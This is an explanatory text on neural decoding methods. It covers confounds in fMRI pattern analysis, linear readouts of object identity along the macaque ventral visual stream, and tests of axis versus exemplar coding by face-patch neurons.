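*Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* explains that blood flow tends to increase with the time a person spends on a task. If one condition takes longer than another, a readout may distinguish them by duration alone. Researchers often check that the group's average reaction times match between conditions, but Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) showed in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* that this check is not enough.

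Suppose 20 people do tasks A and B. Ten are 100 milliseconds slower on A and the other ten are 100 milliseconds slower on B, so averaged over the group, reaction time doesn't differ between the tasks. A voxel's response rises by one unit for every extra 100 milliseconds of reaction time, and its noise has a standard deviation of one unit.

| | Slower on A (10 people) | Slower on B (10 people) | Group average |
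|---|---|---|---|
| Response to A minus response to B | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Decoding accuracy | 69% | 69% | 69% |

A conventional analysis averages the differences, so the two halves cancel. Decoding accuracy doesn't depend on the direction of each person's difference, so it is above chance in everyone and the group average is well above 50%. A researcher could conclude that the region represents the task when its activity reflects only how long each person took.

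Todd and colleagues found this pattern in their own scans of people following different rules for responding to stimuli. Standard pattern analysis appeared to decode the rules from prefrontal cortex, while the conventional analysis showed no effect. When they controlled for each person's reaction times, the decoding result disappeared.

It is less clear how often this happens. Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, replied with data in which reaction time had a negligible effect on rule decoding. But Nakuci (2024) reports that in many brain regions, higher activation went with fast responses in some people and slow responses in others. These differences also produce effects that cancel across the group but not within each person, even if everyone is slower on the same task.

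It makes sense to check each dataset for confounds. *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* decoded whether people were making judgements about themselves or someone else with 63.14% accuracy. Judgements about the self took longer, so the classifier could have been picking up reaction time instead. The researchers then trained the same kind of classifier to separate blocks with short and long reaction times. Its accuracy was 51.71%, not significantly above chance, so reaction time is unlikely to explain the main result.

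### Head motion and coarse spatial biases

A head movement of 0.3 mm shifts a 3 mm voxel by a tenth of its width, so a voxel at the edge of the cortex samples slightly different tissue. If people move more in one condition, perhaps because they press a button harder, a decoder can use the movement to distinguish the conditions. The scanner software estimates head position throughout the scan, and a researcher can test whether those estimates alone predict the condition. Kamitani and Tong also had participants use a bite bar to keep their heads still.

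Eye movements could also have explained the result, since people might move their eyes along the stripes. Kamitani and Tong showed independent gratings on the left and right. Activity in each hemisphere predicted the grating on the opposite side of view with 96.1% accuracy but the grating on the same side with only 54.9%, whereas eye movements would have affected both hemispheres.

The source of the orientation signal is harder to establish. Kamitani and Tong proposed that columns are slightly irregular, so each voxel contains slightly more neurons that prefer one orientation than another. They also noted that uneven blood vessels could have the same effect. A third possibility is a radial bias, in which neurons respond more to lines that point away from the centre of gaze. A tilted grating would then activate some large parts of V1 more than others, and a decoder could identify its orientation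 without column-scale information.

To test this, they divided the visual field into 16 wedges and equalised the average response within each. The typical error rose from 22.7° to 26.7°, still far below the 52.8° expected from guessing, so a radial bias measured this way accounts for only a small part of the result.

*Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* tested the radial-bias explanation using spirals balanced around the radial direction, so that a radial bias could not distinguish them. A linear classifier still told them apart with 68% accuracy. A preference for vertical lines could have helped the classifier, but voxels that preferred horizontal lines were sufficient on their own. Coarse biases towards radial and vertical lines therefore cannot fully explain the result. This does not prove that the signal comes from columns, since blood vessels remain a possible source.

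### Maps of readout weights

Researchers often colour a picture of the brain by the size of each voxel's weight. Such a map would be misleading in Haufe and colleagues' heartbeat example. The best weights there were (1, −1), so the map would colour both channels equally, although channel 2 contained only the heartbeat.

An analyst can again convert the weights by multiplying them by a covariance matrix. Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of the data, which includes the signal as well as the noise. Suppose the brain signal has a variance of 1 and the heartbeat a variance of 4. Channel 1 then has a variance of 5, channel 2 a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4:

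channel 1: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

channel 2: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The pattern (1, 0) correctly places the signal in channel 1 alone. The same mistake can occur with time points instead of channels. A readout that subtracts activity before a stimulus from activity after it gives the earlier period a large weight, even though that period contains no information about the stimulus.

*Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* applied the conversion before testing whether the same voxels contributed most to decoding visual and auditory rules. With raw weights, the comparison could have selected voxels that only help cancel noise.

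### When decoding fails

Pohl and colleagues point out that decoding accuracy gives only a lower bound on the information in a region, because a better decoder or more data might extract more. A scan may also fail to capture information that is present in the region.

Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) tested this in macaques by comparing scans with recordings from single neurons in the face patches, small regions that respond more to faces than to other objects. Both methods revealed which way a face was turned. Neurons in the patches nearest the front of the brain also carried strong information about whose face it was, but the researchers could not decode identity from the voxels. They attributed the difference to how the neurons cluster. Neurons that prefer the same viewpoint tend to be near one another, while neurons that prefer the same person are more mixed in with others, so identity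 signals largely cancel within a voxel.

A failure to decode from voxels therefore does not show that the neurons lack the information. Similarly, one variable, such as viewpoint, may be easier to decode than another, such as identity, because of how the neurons are arranged rather than how much information they carry about each.

### Checks to ask for

The most useful general check is to run the same analysis on inputs for which the right answer is known, including the experimental design, reaction times, head motion and random numbers. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) recommend this in *The Same Analysis Approach*.

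Their main example has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two, the textbook way to cancel order effects. Suppose the brain signal depends only on order, and is 10 on the first trial of each run and 20 on the second. A and B then both average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference.

Leave-one-run-out decoding gives 0% accuracy. Leaving out a run with A first leaves one such run and two with B first. In those three runs, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, so the classifier takes the higher value to mean A. In the test run A is 10 and B is 20, and it gets both wrong. The same happens in every fold. The check reveals the cause:

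| Input to the decoder | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Condition (A = 1, B = 2) | 100% | 100% |
| Run number | 50% | 50% |
| Order within the run | 50% | 0% |
| Reaction time (longer on second trials) | 50% | 0% |
| Random numbers | About 50% on average | About 50% on average |

Leaving out two runs at a time, one of each order, brings the decoding accuracy for order back to 50%. The researchers could have found and fixed the problem before scanning anyone. An ordinary t-test on the reaction times would have missed it, so the control analysis has to use the same method as the main one.

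Once a check finds a confound, the method used to remove it can also affect decoding accuracy. Snoek and colleagues compared the common methods using simulations and real brain scans. Discarding participants until the groups matched made accuracy too high, because it tended to remove the cases that were hardest to classify. Estimating the confound's effect on each voxel from the whole dataset and subtracting it made accuracy too low, sometimes significantly below chance. Estimating the effect from the training data in each fold and subtracting it from both training and test data gave plausible results. Even this method can remove real signal if the confound results from the process under study, as reaction time often does.

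A paper that reports no decodable information should show that its method could have found some. *How large an effect would we have seen?* (2026), a paper on decoding speech from scalp recordings, does this with positive controls and detection floors. A positive control is a variable that should be decodable from the same data, such as whether the person was looking at a picture or a blank screen. A detection floor is the smallest effect the analysis could reliably find. Researchers can estimate it by adding artificial differences of known size to the recordings. If the floor is 60% accuracy, a null result is compatible with a true accuracy of 55%.

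## Comparing linear readouts along the visual pathway for objects

Electrodes avoid the averaging that obscures identity signals in brain scans, and in monkeys researchers can place them at several points along the ventral visual stream, the pathway that carries information about objects. It runs from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to V1, then through V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT), its last stage. Fitting the same kind of linear readout at different stages shows where an object's identity becomes available to a weighted sum of neural responses.

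### Tangled object manifolds

About a million cells carry the image from each retina to the brain, so each glimpse of an object is a point in a space with about a million axes, one for each cell. The point moves if the object shifts, turns or comes closer, or if the light changes. An object manifold is the set of all points that one object can produce. For a face that only turns left and right and tilts up and down, the manifold is a curved two-dimensional surface.

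DiCarlo and Cox (2007) argue in *Untangling invariant object recognition* that the main difficulty in everyday recognition is the format of this information. The manifolds of two faces usually don't touch, so retinal activity distinguishes the faces. But the manifolds are folded around each other like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, so no flat boundary can separate them. Untangling is a change of representation that makes a flat boundary possible.

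In a simple case, two neurons respond to two objects, A and B, as each object rotates through a full turn. Measured from baseline, the responses to A form a ring of radius 1, and the responses to B form a ring of radius 2 around the same centre. No straight line separates the rings. The best line just touches the inner ring and correctly classifies every view of A but only a third of the views of B, for an overall accuracy of 67%.

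A third neuron that responds to the squared radius, r₁² + r₂², would have a response of 1 to every view of A and 4 to every view of B, so a threshold of 2.5 would separate the objects perfectly. This neuron adds no information, because its response depends entirely on the other two, but it has to be nonlinear. If it took a weighted sum of the first two neurons, any linear readout of all three would still be a weighted sum of the first two and couldn't separate the rings.

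This step also preserves the object's pose, because the first two neurons still give the position around each ring. DiCarlo and Cox think IT works in a similar way, with manifolds that are flattened and lined up with one another. The textbook view at the time was that an ideal IT neuron responds identically to an object in every position and pose. That would collapse each manifold to a single point, which would make identity easy to read but would lose the object's position and pose.

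They simulated 500 neurons of each kind, and identity was easy to separate in both populations. However, they chose suitable tuning curves for the simulated IT neurons instead of deriving them from images. The simulation therefore illustrates what such a population could do, but recordings are needed to establish whether IT does it.

### Reading objects from IT

Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, recorded from more than 300 sites in IT while two monkeys passively looked at pictures. Each site was one electrode position, which usually picked up several neighbouring neurons. The 77 greyscale pictures fell into eight groups: toys, foods, human faces, monkey faces, hands and other body parts, vehicles, box outlines, and cats and dogs.

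For each group, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate it from the others, using spikes from 100 to 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. They took the group whose classifier had the highest output as the answer. They identified individual objects the same way, with 77 classifiers.

| Task | Chance | 100 sites | 256 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among 8 categories | 12.5% | 81% | 94% |
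| Choose among 77 objects | 1.3% | 49% | 72% |

Activity from 256 sites in a single 12.5-millisecond window was enough to classify objects by category with 70% accuracy, although each site produced only 0.18 spikes on average in that window. With more than 64 sites, nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones.

These scores come from new presentations of the same 77 pictures, and a classifier reading signals from the retina might also do well on that test. Hung and colleagues therefore trained classifiers with each object at one size in the centre of gaze, then tested them with objects at half or double the size, or shifted by 2° or 4°. Accuracy fell by less than 10%. When they trained classifiers on 70% of the pictures and tested them on the remaining 30%, accuracy for categories was only slightly lower than before.

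The researchers also replaced the eight groups with random sets of objects, and accuracy fell considerably. The classifiers had as many weights as before, so the original result depended on IT responding similarly to objects of the same kind.

DiCarlo and Cox report that the same classifiers failed on a V1 population of equal size, but this comparison with an earlier stage was weaker because the V1 population was simulated.

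### From V4 to IT

Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, compared populations of neurons in V4 and IT. The two populations encoded natural images about equally well, so a general difference in signal quality is unlikely to explain the other differences between them. Scrambling the images affected IT much more than V4, which suggests that IT neurons depend more on particular combinations of features. IT was also better at distinguishing objects across changes in position, size and surroundings.

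They traced this improvement to two properties of single neurons. IT neurons respond to larger parts of the visual field, and they are better at keeping the same order of preference among objects when the objects move. A hypothetical pair of neurons shows why the order matters:

| Object and position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, centre | 40 | 20 | +20 | 60 |
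| Chair, centre | 20 | 40 | −20 | 60 |
| Car, side | 20 | 10 | +10 | 30 |
| Chair, side | 10 | 20 | −10 | 30 |

Both neurons fire half as much when the object is off to the side, so neither is invariant to position. But in both positions, neuron 1 fires more for the car and neuron 2 fires more for the chair. The sign of the difference between their firing rates therefore identifies the object, and the sum of the rates identifies its position.

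In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) call this property "tolerance" and consider it more important than invariance in single neurons. They note that most IT neurons respond to many different objects, and that the most selective ones tend to be the least tolerant of changes in position, size and clutter. If each neuron detected one object wherever it appeared, the most selective neurons would be the most tolerant. Yet a linear readout of a few hundred IT neurons transfers almost perfectly across shifts of up to 3° and threefold changes in size.

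### Predicting human performance

A readout that resembles the one behind behaviour should be less accurate on the tasks that subjects find harder, so high accuracy on a few tasks isn't enough to show a resemblance. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) tested for this pattern on a much larger scale in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*.

The study used 64 three-dimensional models, eight from each of eight categories, to make 5,760 images with unrelated natural backgrounds. At the highest level of variation, the objects could differ widely in position, size and pose. The 104 participants saw images for 100 milliseconds each and chose among eight answers. Some had to name the category, while others had to identify which of eight cars or eight faces was shown. This gave 64 tests, ranging from very easy (a d′ of about 5, or 99% correct) to very hard (a d′ of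 about 0.5, or 60% correct).

The researchers showed the same images to two monkeys, whose only task was to keep looking at a dot, and recorded responses from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. They fitted linear readouts to firing rates between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image appeared and tested the readouts on new images. They then ranked the 64 tests by difficulty, once for the readout and once for people, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

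The typical correlation between one person and the whole group was 0.93. With about 100 or more IT sites, the readout matched the group as well as an individual person did. Readouts from V4, simulated V1 and the image's pixels all matched the group far less well. Dividing the IT response into finer time windows did not improve the match.

Matching people's accuracy as well as their pattern of difficulty would take more neurons than anyone recorded. Majaj and colleagues extrapolated a requirement of about 529 IT sites, with each site's response averaged over repeated presentations. They doubled this number because each site picked up several neurons, and multiplied it by 60 because a person sees each image only once. This gives roughly 60,000 neurons, but noise shared between neurons could change the estimate considerably.

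By the same extrapolation, a V4 readout would need about 22,000 averaged sites to match people's typical accuracy. Even then, its pattern of accuracy across tests would differ from people's, because V4 readouts did better than people on some tests in which objects barely varied and much worse when objects varied a lot.

The study compared human behaviour with monkey neurons, assuming that the two species find the same tests difficult. It also predicted only average accuracy on each test, so a readout could match people well while making mistakes on different images. A good match does not show that the brain uses IT in this way, although DiCarlo and colleagues report that damaging or inactivating IT can impair object recognition.

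### Position, size and pose

Hung and colleagues had already found that their IT sites carried coarse information about position and size. A site's contribution to reading position or size correlated only weakly with its contribution to reading category. If the visual system recognised objects by discarding everything except identity, position should become harder to decode at later stages.

Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) tested the idea directly with the kind of cluttered images that Majaj and colleagues used. They found that position, size and pose were easier to decode from IT than from earlier areas. *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) cites this result against the view that IT ignores changes in these properties, and adds that people can recognise the same rotation in objects they have not seen before.

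Linear readouts of an object's position in a photograph are better from IT than from earlier areas, even though neurons in earlier areas respond to much smaller parts of the visual field. When a single shape appears on a blank screen, the earlier neurons that fire show where it is. But a photograph has edges everywhere, so finding the object's position requires separating the object from its background, which is a nonlinear problem much like recognising it.

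A population can keep identity and position without letting one interfere with the other. Factorization is the degree to which different variables change activity along different directions. In the car and chair example, the difference between the neurons carries identity, but it shrinks when the object moves to the side. Suppose that moving to the side instead lowered both neurons' rates by 10:

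| Object and position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, centre | 40 | 20 | +20 | 60 |
| Chair, centre | 20 | 40 | −20 | 60 |
| Car, side | 30 | 10 | +20 | 40 |
| Chair, side | 10 | 30 | −20 | 40 |

Position now changes only the sum. If the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 10, d′ for identity is 4 in both positions, which gives 98% accuracy. In the first version, d′ falls from 4 to 2 when the object moves, and accuracy drops to 84%.

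To measure factorization, a researcher finds the directions along which one variable changes activity and calculates how much of the change caused by another variable lies along them. In the first version, moving the car changes activity by (−20, −10), and 10% of the squared length of that change lies along the identity direction. In the second version, moving the car changes activity by (−10, −10), and none of that change lies along the identity direction. Both neurons still respond to both variables, so factorization does not require separate groups of neurons for identity and position.

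### Images that take longer

Hung and colleagues' fast readout supported the view that recognition is mostly feedforward, meaning that signals pass from one area to the next without looping back. DiCarlo and colleagues adopted this view as their working assumption in 2012. It is a reasonable account of how the brain recognizes objects in many images, but objects in some images take longer to recognize.

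Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, selected images that monkeys recognised better than feedforward artificial networks did. Linear readouts of IT gave the correct answer for these images about 30 milliseconds later than for images that monkeys and networks both recognised well. The networks' top layers predicted about 50% of the image-driven variation in IT at the start of the response, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, when the correct answers for many of the hard images emerged.

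Both results suggest recurrent processing, in which neurons exchange signals within an area or send them back to earlier areas. Successive areas respond about 10 milliseconds apart, according to DiCarlo and colleagues, so a 30-millisecond delay leaves time for such exchanges. The timing is indirect evidence, because some feedforward signals might be slower. A more direct test would be to disrupt the recurrent connections and check whether the late answers disappear.

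Majaj and colleagues' results are compatible with this delay. Their readout still matched the human pattern when they moved the time window later by nearly 100 milliseconds, but each score was an average over many images. A readout can therefore score well overall while its answers to the hardest images are still developing.

The choice of labels also affects timing. Dehaqani, Vahabie and Esteky (2016) found that IT neurons represented mid-level categories, such as human faces, earlier than broad ones, such as animals, or fine distinctions, such as whose face it was. A researcher who compared the latency of "face" for easy images with the latency of "animal" for hard ones could mistake this difference in timing for extra processing of the hard images.

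### What a fair comparison has to control

Recording more neurons can make an area look less tangled. If neurons are equally informative and have independent noise, d′ grows with the square root of their number. With a d′ of 0.2 per neuron, 100 neurons give a combined d′ of 2 and 84% accuracy, while 400 give a d′ of 4 and 98%. A researcher who recorded 100 neurons in V4 and 400 in IT would therefore find much higher accuracy in IT, even if the neurons in both areas were equally informative.

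Majaj and colleagues avoided this by using 128 sites from each area in their main comparison. Equal samples may still be different fractions of the two areas, so the pattern of results matters more than overall accuracy. Adding V4 sites raised accuracy but did not produce the human pattern.

Noise can be misleading in the same way. Rust and DiCarlo found that V4 and IT encoded natural images equally well. This is the best control here because it shows that the V4 population was informative about images even though it transferred less well. Noise shared between neurons is harder to check. Hung and colleagues recorded their sites at different times, so they had to assume that the noise was independent. Majaj and colleagues recorded many sites together and could remove shared noise by shuffling the trials. Removing it did not change how well the IT readout matched human performance.

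V4's small receptive fields do not seem to explain its poor results. To test this explanation, Majaj and colleagues ran 32 tests in which every object was in the centre of the image. With 58 sites from each area, the correlation with human performance was 0.87 for IT and −0.20 for V4. V4 readouts beat people on 12 of these tests, so a general lack of information does not explain the low correlation. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* reports a similar check with letters of three sizes, from 0.8° to 1.6° across. If small receptive fields were the reason for V4's lower scores, its disadvantage should have disappeared for small letters, but IT did better at every size.

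The images can also make a comparison too easy. If most planes appear against the sky, a readout can succeed by detecting sky, and early visual areas will do well. Majaj and colleagues chose backgrounds at random and also tested readouts of the raw pixels, and these pixel readouts failed to reproduce the human pattern. Running the pixel test on a new set of images is an easy way to find such shortcuts before recording any neurons.

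These controls make the difference between V4 and IT fairly convincing. The evidence about V1 is less direct, because both Hung's and Majaj's groups used simulated V1 neurons.

*Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* (2025) used recordings from V1, V2 and V4 to study textures instead of objects. The researchers varied the contrast of each image and whether it had the structure of a natural texture or was noise. Contrast affected neurons in all three areas, but natural structure affected only those in V2 and V4. V4 neurons differed enough in their texture tuning to support a readout that worked regardless of contrast. The arithmetic resembles that of the car and chair example, where a weighted difference between neurons with opposite preferences identified the object in both positions.

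Rodents can also recognise objects across changes in appearance, as DiCarlo and colleagues note. *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* (2024) examined how mice and their neurons distinguish natural textures from scrambled versions with the same average strength at each orientation. The mice may have relied on structures that repeat across the image, such as long bands of contour, which scrambling removes. Textures have similar statistics throughout, unlike objects and faces, and the researchers say that extending their findings to these will require further experiments.

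## Testing whether single neurons follow an axis in the face patches

A linear readout can identify objects from IT activity without revealing what any single neuron computes. It could work with neurons that each fire most for one remembered object, or with neurons whose firing rises steadily with some feature of the image. Researchers need an encoding model of each neuron to distinguish these two possibilities.

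The face patches suit this test because all faces have the same basic layout, so a fairly short list of numbers can describe almost any face. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, had already found that most tuning in the middle face patch was ramp-shaped. For example, a neuron might fire least when the eyes were closest together and most when they were farthest apart.

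In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) extended the test to realistic faces. They recorded 205 face-selective cells in two monkeys, 106 from the middle lateral and middle fundus patches (ML and MF) and 99 from the anterior medial patch (AM), which earlier work suggests is the last stage of face processing in IT.

### A space of faces

Chang and Tsao started with 200 photographs of faces seen from the front and marked 58 landmarks on each. The positions of the landmarks describe the shape of the face. The researchers then warped each photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions. They called the remaining differences "appearance", which includes hair colour and the brightness of the eyes.

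Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most. Chang and Tsao kept the first 25 directions for shape and the first 25 for appearance, so each face became a list of 50 numbers, **f**, with the average face at zero. Most of these dimensions alter several parts of the face at once. The first shape dimension, for example, changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They generated 2,000 new faces by drawing random values for all 50 dimensions, and showed each face to the monkeys for 150 milliseconds at a time.

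### Axis cells and exemplar cells

In the axis model, a cell's response is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

r = **c**·**f** + c₀

The equation has the same form as a linear readout, but the weights apply to features of the face instead of to neurons. The direction of **c** is the cell's preferred axis. The main alternative is the exemplar model, in which a cell responds most to one stored face and progressively less to faces farther from it in face space.

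Suppose faces have only two features, and an axis cell has **c** = (0.6, 0.8) and c₀ = 20 spikes per second. An exemplar cell fires 30 spikes per second to its stored face at (6, 8), and its rate falls by one spike per second for each unit of distance from that face.

| Face | Axis cell | Exemplar cell |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the average face | 20 | 20 |
| (6, 8), the stored face | 30 | 30 |
| (12, 16), twice as far from average | 40 | 20 |
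| (14, 2), to one side of the axis | 30 | 20 |
| (−2, 14), to the other side | 30 | 20 |

The last two faces lie 10 units from the stored face, at right angles to the preferred axis. Moving in that direction raises one feature by 0.8 for every 0.6 it lowers the other, and 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the axis cell's response stays the same. With 50 features, there are 49 independent directions in which a face can change without affecting an axis cell. An exemplar cell's response should drop when the face changes in any of these directions.

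### Changing a face without changing the response

Chang and Tsao estimated each cell's axis from its responses to the 2,000 faces, then looked at how its firing changed in directions perpendicular to that axis. AM cells' firing hardly changed in these directions. Simulated exemplar cells with the same amount of noise showed a clear peak.

In a stricter test, the researchers calculated a cell's axis during the recording and immediately made new faces for that cell. Each set of faces varied along the axis and along one direction at right angles to it. In the 22 cells tested this way, responses varied only 8.5% as much in the perpendicular direction as along the axis. Some faces that produced nearly identical responses looked very different from one another.

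This result also explains why a few AM cells respond to only a handful of faces. Physiologists had taken these cells for detectors of particular people, but Chang and Tsao found that their responses, too, barely changed at right angles to the axis and rose very steeply near one end of it. In the example, a cell that fired only when 0.6f₁ + 0.8f₂ exceeded 9 would respond to both (14, 2) and (−2, 14), which need not look alike. Such a cell would pass the flatness test because its response depends on a single axis, even though its firing rate is not a linear function of the features.

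They therefore allowed for a curved ramp when comparing the two models' predictions. They fitted both models to the cells' responses to 1,900 faces and tested them on another 100. Across 32 cells, the axis model explained an average of 57% of the variance in responses, and the exemplar model 42%. Because of noise in the responses, no model could have explained more than about 71%.

An exemplar cell whose stored face lies very far from the average face is almost indistinguishable from an axis cell. If the average face were at the origin and the stored face at (60, 80), moving 10 units from the average towards the stored face would cut the distance between them from 100 to 90, while moving 10 units sideways would change it only to 100.5. Chang and Tsao limited stored faces to twice the typical distance of real faces from the average, so they ruled out only exemplars within that range.

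The result also depends on the features, because a neuron's response can be linear in one description of a face and quite nonlinear in another. When 50 principal components of the raw images replaced the shape and appearance features, the axis model explained only about 30% of the variance.

### Reconstructing faces from 205 cells

If cells follow axes, a linear readout can recover the features. Suppose a second cell has the same baseline and weights of (0.8, −0.6), and both cells fire 30 spikes per second, 10 above baseline. The face's feature values are then 10 × (0.6, 0.8) + 10 × (0.8, −0.6) = (14, 2). The readout needs two cells with different axes because many other faces would produce the same firing rate in either cell alone.

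Chang and Tsao fitted such a readout to the responses to 1,999 faces and used it to estimate the 50 features of the remaining face, repeating this for every face. The faces they redrew from these estimates closely resembled the originals. When they compared each estimate with 40 candidate faces, the closest candidate was the correct one about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. The middle patches gave better estimates of shape and AM gave better estimates of appearance, so combining them helped.

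The reconstructions look so good partly because the researchers generated every face from 50 numbers, and recovering those numbers is enough to redraw the face. They also recorded the cells one after another, so the result leaves out noise shared between cells.

### From faces to other objects

Objects in general have no common set of landmarks, so Bao, She and colleagues (2020), in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, took their features from AlexNet, an artificial network trained to classify photographs. They passed pictures of objects through the network and reduced the activations in one of its later layers to 50 principal components, which captured 85% of the variation.

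With these features as **f**, the same equation described cells across much of IT. In 29 cells with enough data for the comparison, the axis model explained 49% of the variance, which was 56% of what any model could have explained given the noise. That is a good fit for such a simple model, but it leaves almost half of the explainable variance unexplained. Adding squared terms made little difference, because their coefficients averaged about 3% of the size of the linear ones.

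Bao and colleagues also found that cells with similar weights on the first two components cluster in IT. They identified four networks of these cells, one of which is made up of the face patches. On this view, the face patches are part of a general map of objects, and face cells should respond to a clock or a chair by the same rule as to a face.

### Recognition and local features

In a commentary with the same title as the original paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) disputed that Chang and Tsao had explained how primates recognise individuals. They called the idea of one neuron for each face a straw man, since researchers had proposed population codes for faces decades earlier. They are right about the history, but Chang and Tsao tested a less extreme exemplar model than that, in which each cell responds to many faces in proportion to their similarity to the cell's stored face.

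Rossion and Taubert also asked what result would have counted against the axis model, and whether a 50-dimensional space built from pictures of round fruit would have worked just as well. The poor fit with features from raw images is a partial answer, because it shows that not every 50-dimensional description works.

Rossion and Taubert's strongest objection is based on monkeys' behaviour. Monkeys need hundreds of training trials to tell individual monkey faces apart in the laboratory, and they do much worse with new photographs. Destroying the part of the temporal lobe where physiologists usually record face cells has only a small effect on monkeys' recognition of individuals, but it severely impairs their ability to judge where another animal is looking. Rossion and Taubert add that someone could probably decode spoken words from a monkey's auditory cortex, although the monkey does not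 understand them. Chang and Tsao's data cannot answer this objection, because their monkeys did not have to recognise anyone. However, electrically stimulating face patches distorts how monkeys perceive faces, which is more direct evidence about what the patches do.

In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) asked which features the cells respond to. They cut photographs of ten monkeys into parts and recombined them, for example by putting each monkey's eyes in a face with each of the ten mouths. They then recorded 208 face-selective neurons in AM and another anterior patch.

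Most responses depended mainly on one part. In one AM neuron, changing the eyes accounted for 38% of the variance in firing and changing the mouth for 2%. The same eyes made the neuron fire whether they appeared in a face, on a whole monkey or in a landscape. Across the population, combinations of parts explained very little beyond the parts' separate effects.

A linear model predicts this additivity. The results are also compatible with Chang and Tsao's holistic dimensions, because the same cell can look local or holistic depending on the dimensions used to describe faces. Suppose raising dimension 1 moves the eyes and mouth up together, while raising dimension 2 moves the eyes up and the mouth down. A cell that responds only to the height of the eyes then has equal weights on both dimensions, and an experimenter who varied the two dimensions would find an axis that seems to involve the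 whole face.

A disagreement remains about tuning within each facial part. Some of the neurons Waidmann and colleagues recorded responded strongly to the eyes of only one or two monkeys. These responses could rise steeply toward one end of an axis or peak around particular eyes, and ten pairs of eyes are too few to tell which. Recording responses to generated eyes that vary continuously along and across a neuron's axis, as Chang and Tsao did with whole faces, could settle the question.

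### Familiar faces

Chang and Tsao used unfamiliar faces. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024), She, Benna and colleagues tested whether a cell keeps the same axis for familiar ones. They showed monkeys pictures and videos of certain monkey faces every day for at least a month. They then showed 36 familiar faces mixed with 1,000 unfamiliar ones while recording from AM and two patches further along, one in the perirhinal cortex, an area important for visual memory, and one at the tip of the temporal lobe.

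An axis estimated from only 36 faces is noisy, so it would differ somewhat from one estimated from 1,000 faces even if familiarity had no effect. The researchers therefore set aside 36 unfamiliar faces and compared the axis from each set of 36, familiar and unfamiliar, with the axis from the remaining unfamiliar faces. At first, both matched it equally well. The familiar axis then began to diverge in AM about 105 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and later in the perirhinal patch. The change was much weaker at the tip of the temporal lobe.

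Familiar pictures often produce weaker responses, but a general weakening could not explain the result. If a cell fired half as much for every familiar face, the one furthest along its axis would still produce the strongest response. But these cells often responded most to familiar faces near the middle of the axis. The effect also remained when the researchers matched the two sets for features.

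Because of this change, a linear readout trained on unfamiliar faces estimated familiar ones well from early activity but poorly from late activity. Whether a familiar face produced more or less firing overall depended on how often familiar faces appeared in the session, but the axis changed in both versions of the experiment.

### A switch at 100 milliseconds

In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found a larger change that does not depend on familiarity. If face cells are part of a general map of objects, each cell should have the same preferred axis whether it is measured with faces or with other objects. The researchers tested this with 1,525 human faces and 1,392 objects, using 60 features from AlexNet. Their main recordings included 310 visually responsive cells in ML and 153 in AM.

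They compared axes fitted separately to faces and objects in 151 ML cells that preferred faces and whose responses to new images could be partly predicted by a linear model. The object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the feature space that faces occupy, so cells tended to fire more for objects with more face-like features. The face axes of the same cells pointed in many different directions. Across cells, the face and object weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.16 for the first feature and −0.07 for the second). An axis fitted to faces explained none of the variance in responses to objects, and vice versa.

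Fitted models often fail on images unlike those used for fitting, so the two estimates could have disagreed even if each cell had one axis. The researchers checked this by running the same analysis on face-selective units in AlexNet, which have a single axis in this space by construction. The units' face and object axes were correlated, so the method would have detected a shared axis in the cells if there were one.

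The responses described so far were averaged over the period from 50 to 220 milliseconds after the picture appeared. When Shi and colleagues refitted the axes in 20-millisecond windows, they found that the face and object axes were aligned from about 50 to 100 milliseconds. At around 100 milliseconds, the face axis reversed in the first two dimensions, while the object axis stayed the same. Tuning clearly flipped in this way in 62% of ML cells and, slightly later, in 57% of AM cells.

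The averaged analysis had mixed two different codes together. If a cell's weight on a feature is +10 in the first half of the response and −10 in the second, its average weight is zero, so the cell appears not to respond to that feature.

The early code is useful for detecting faces, because every cell fires more for images that look more like a face, but it does little to show whose face it is. After the switch, cells became tuned to many finer features, which differed from cell to cell. Linear readouts of large groups of cells reconstructed faces better from late activity than from early activity, although for small groups early activity was better. A readout trained on one period failed completely on the other.

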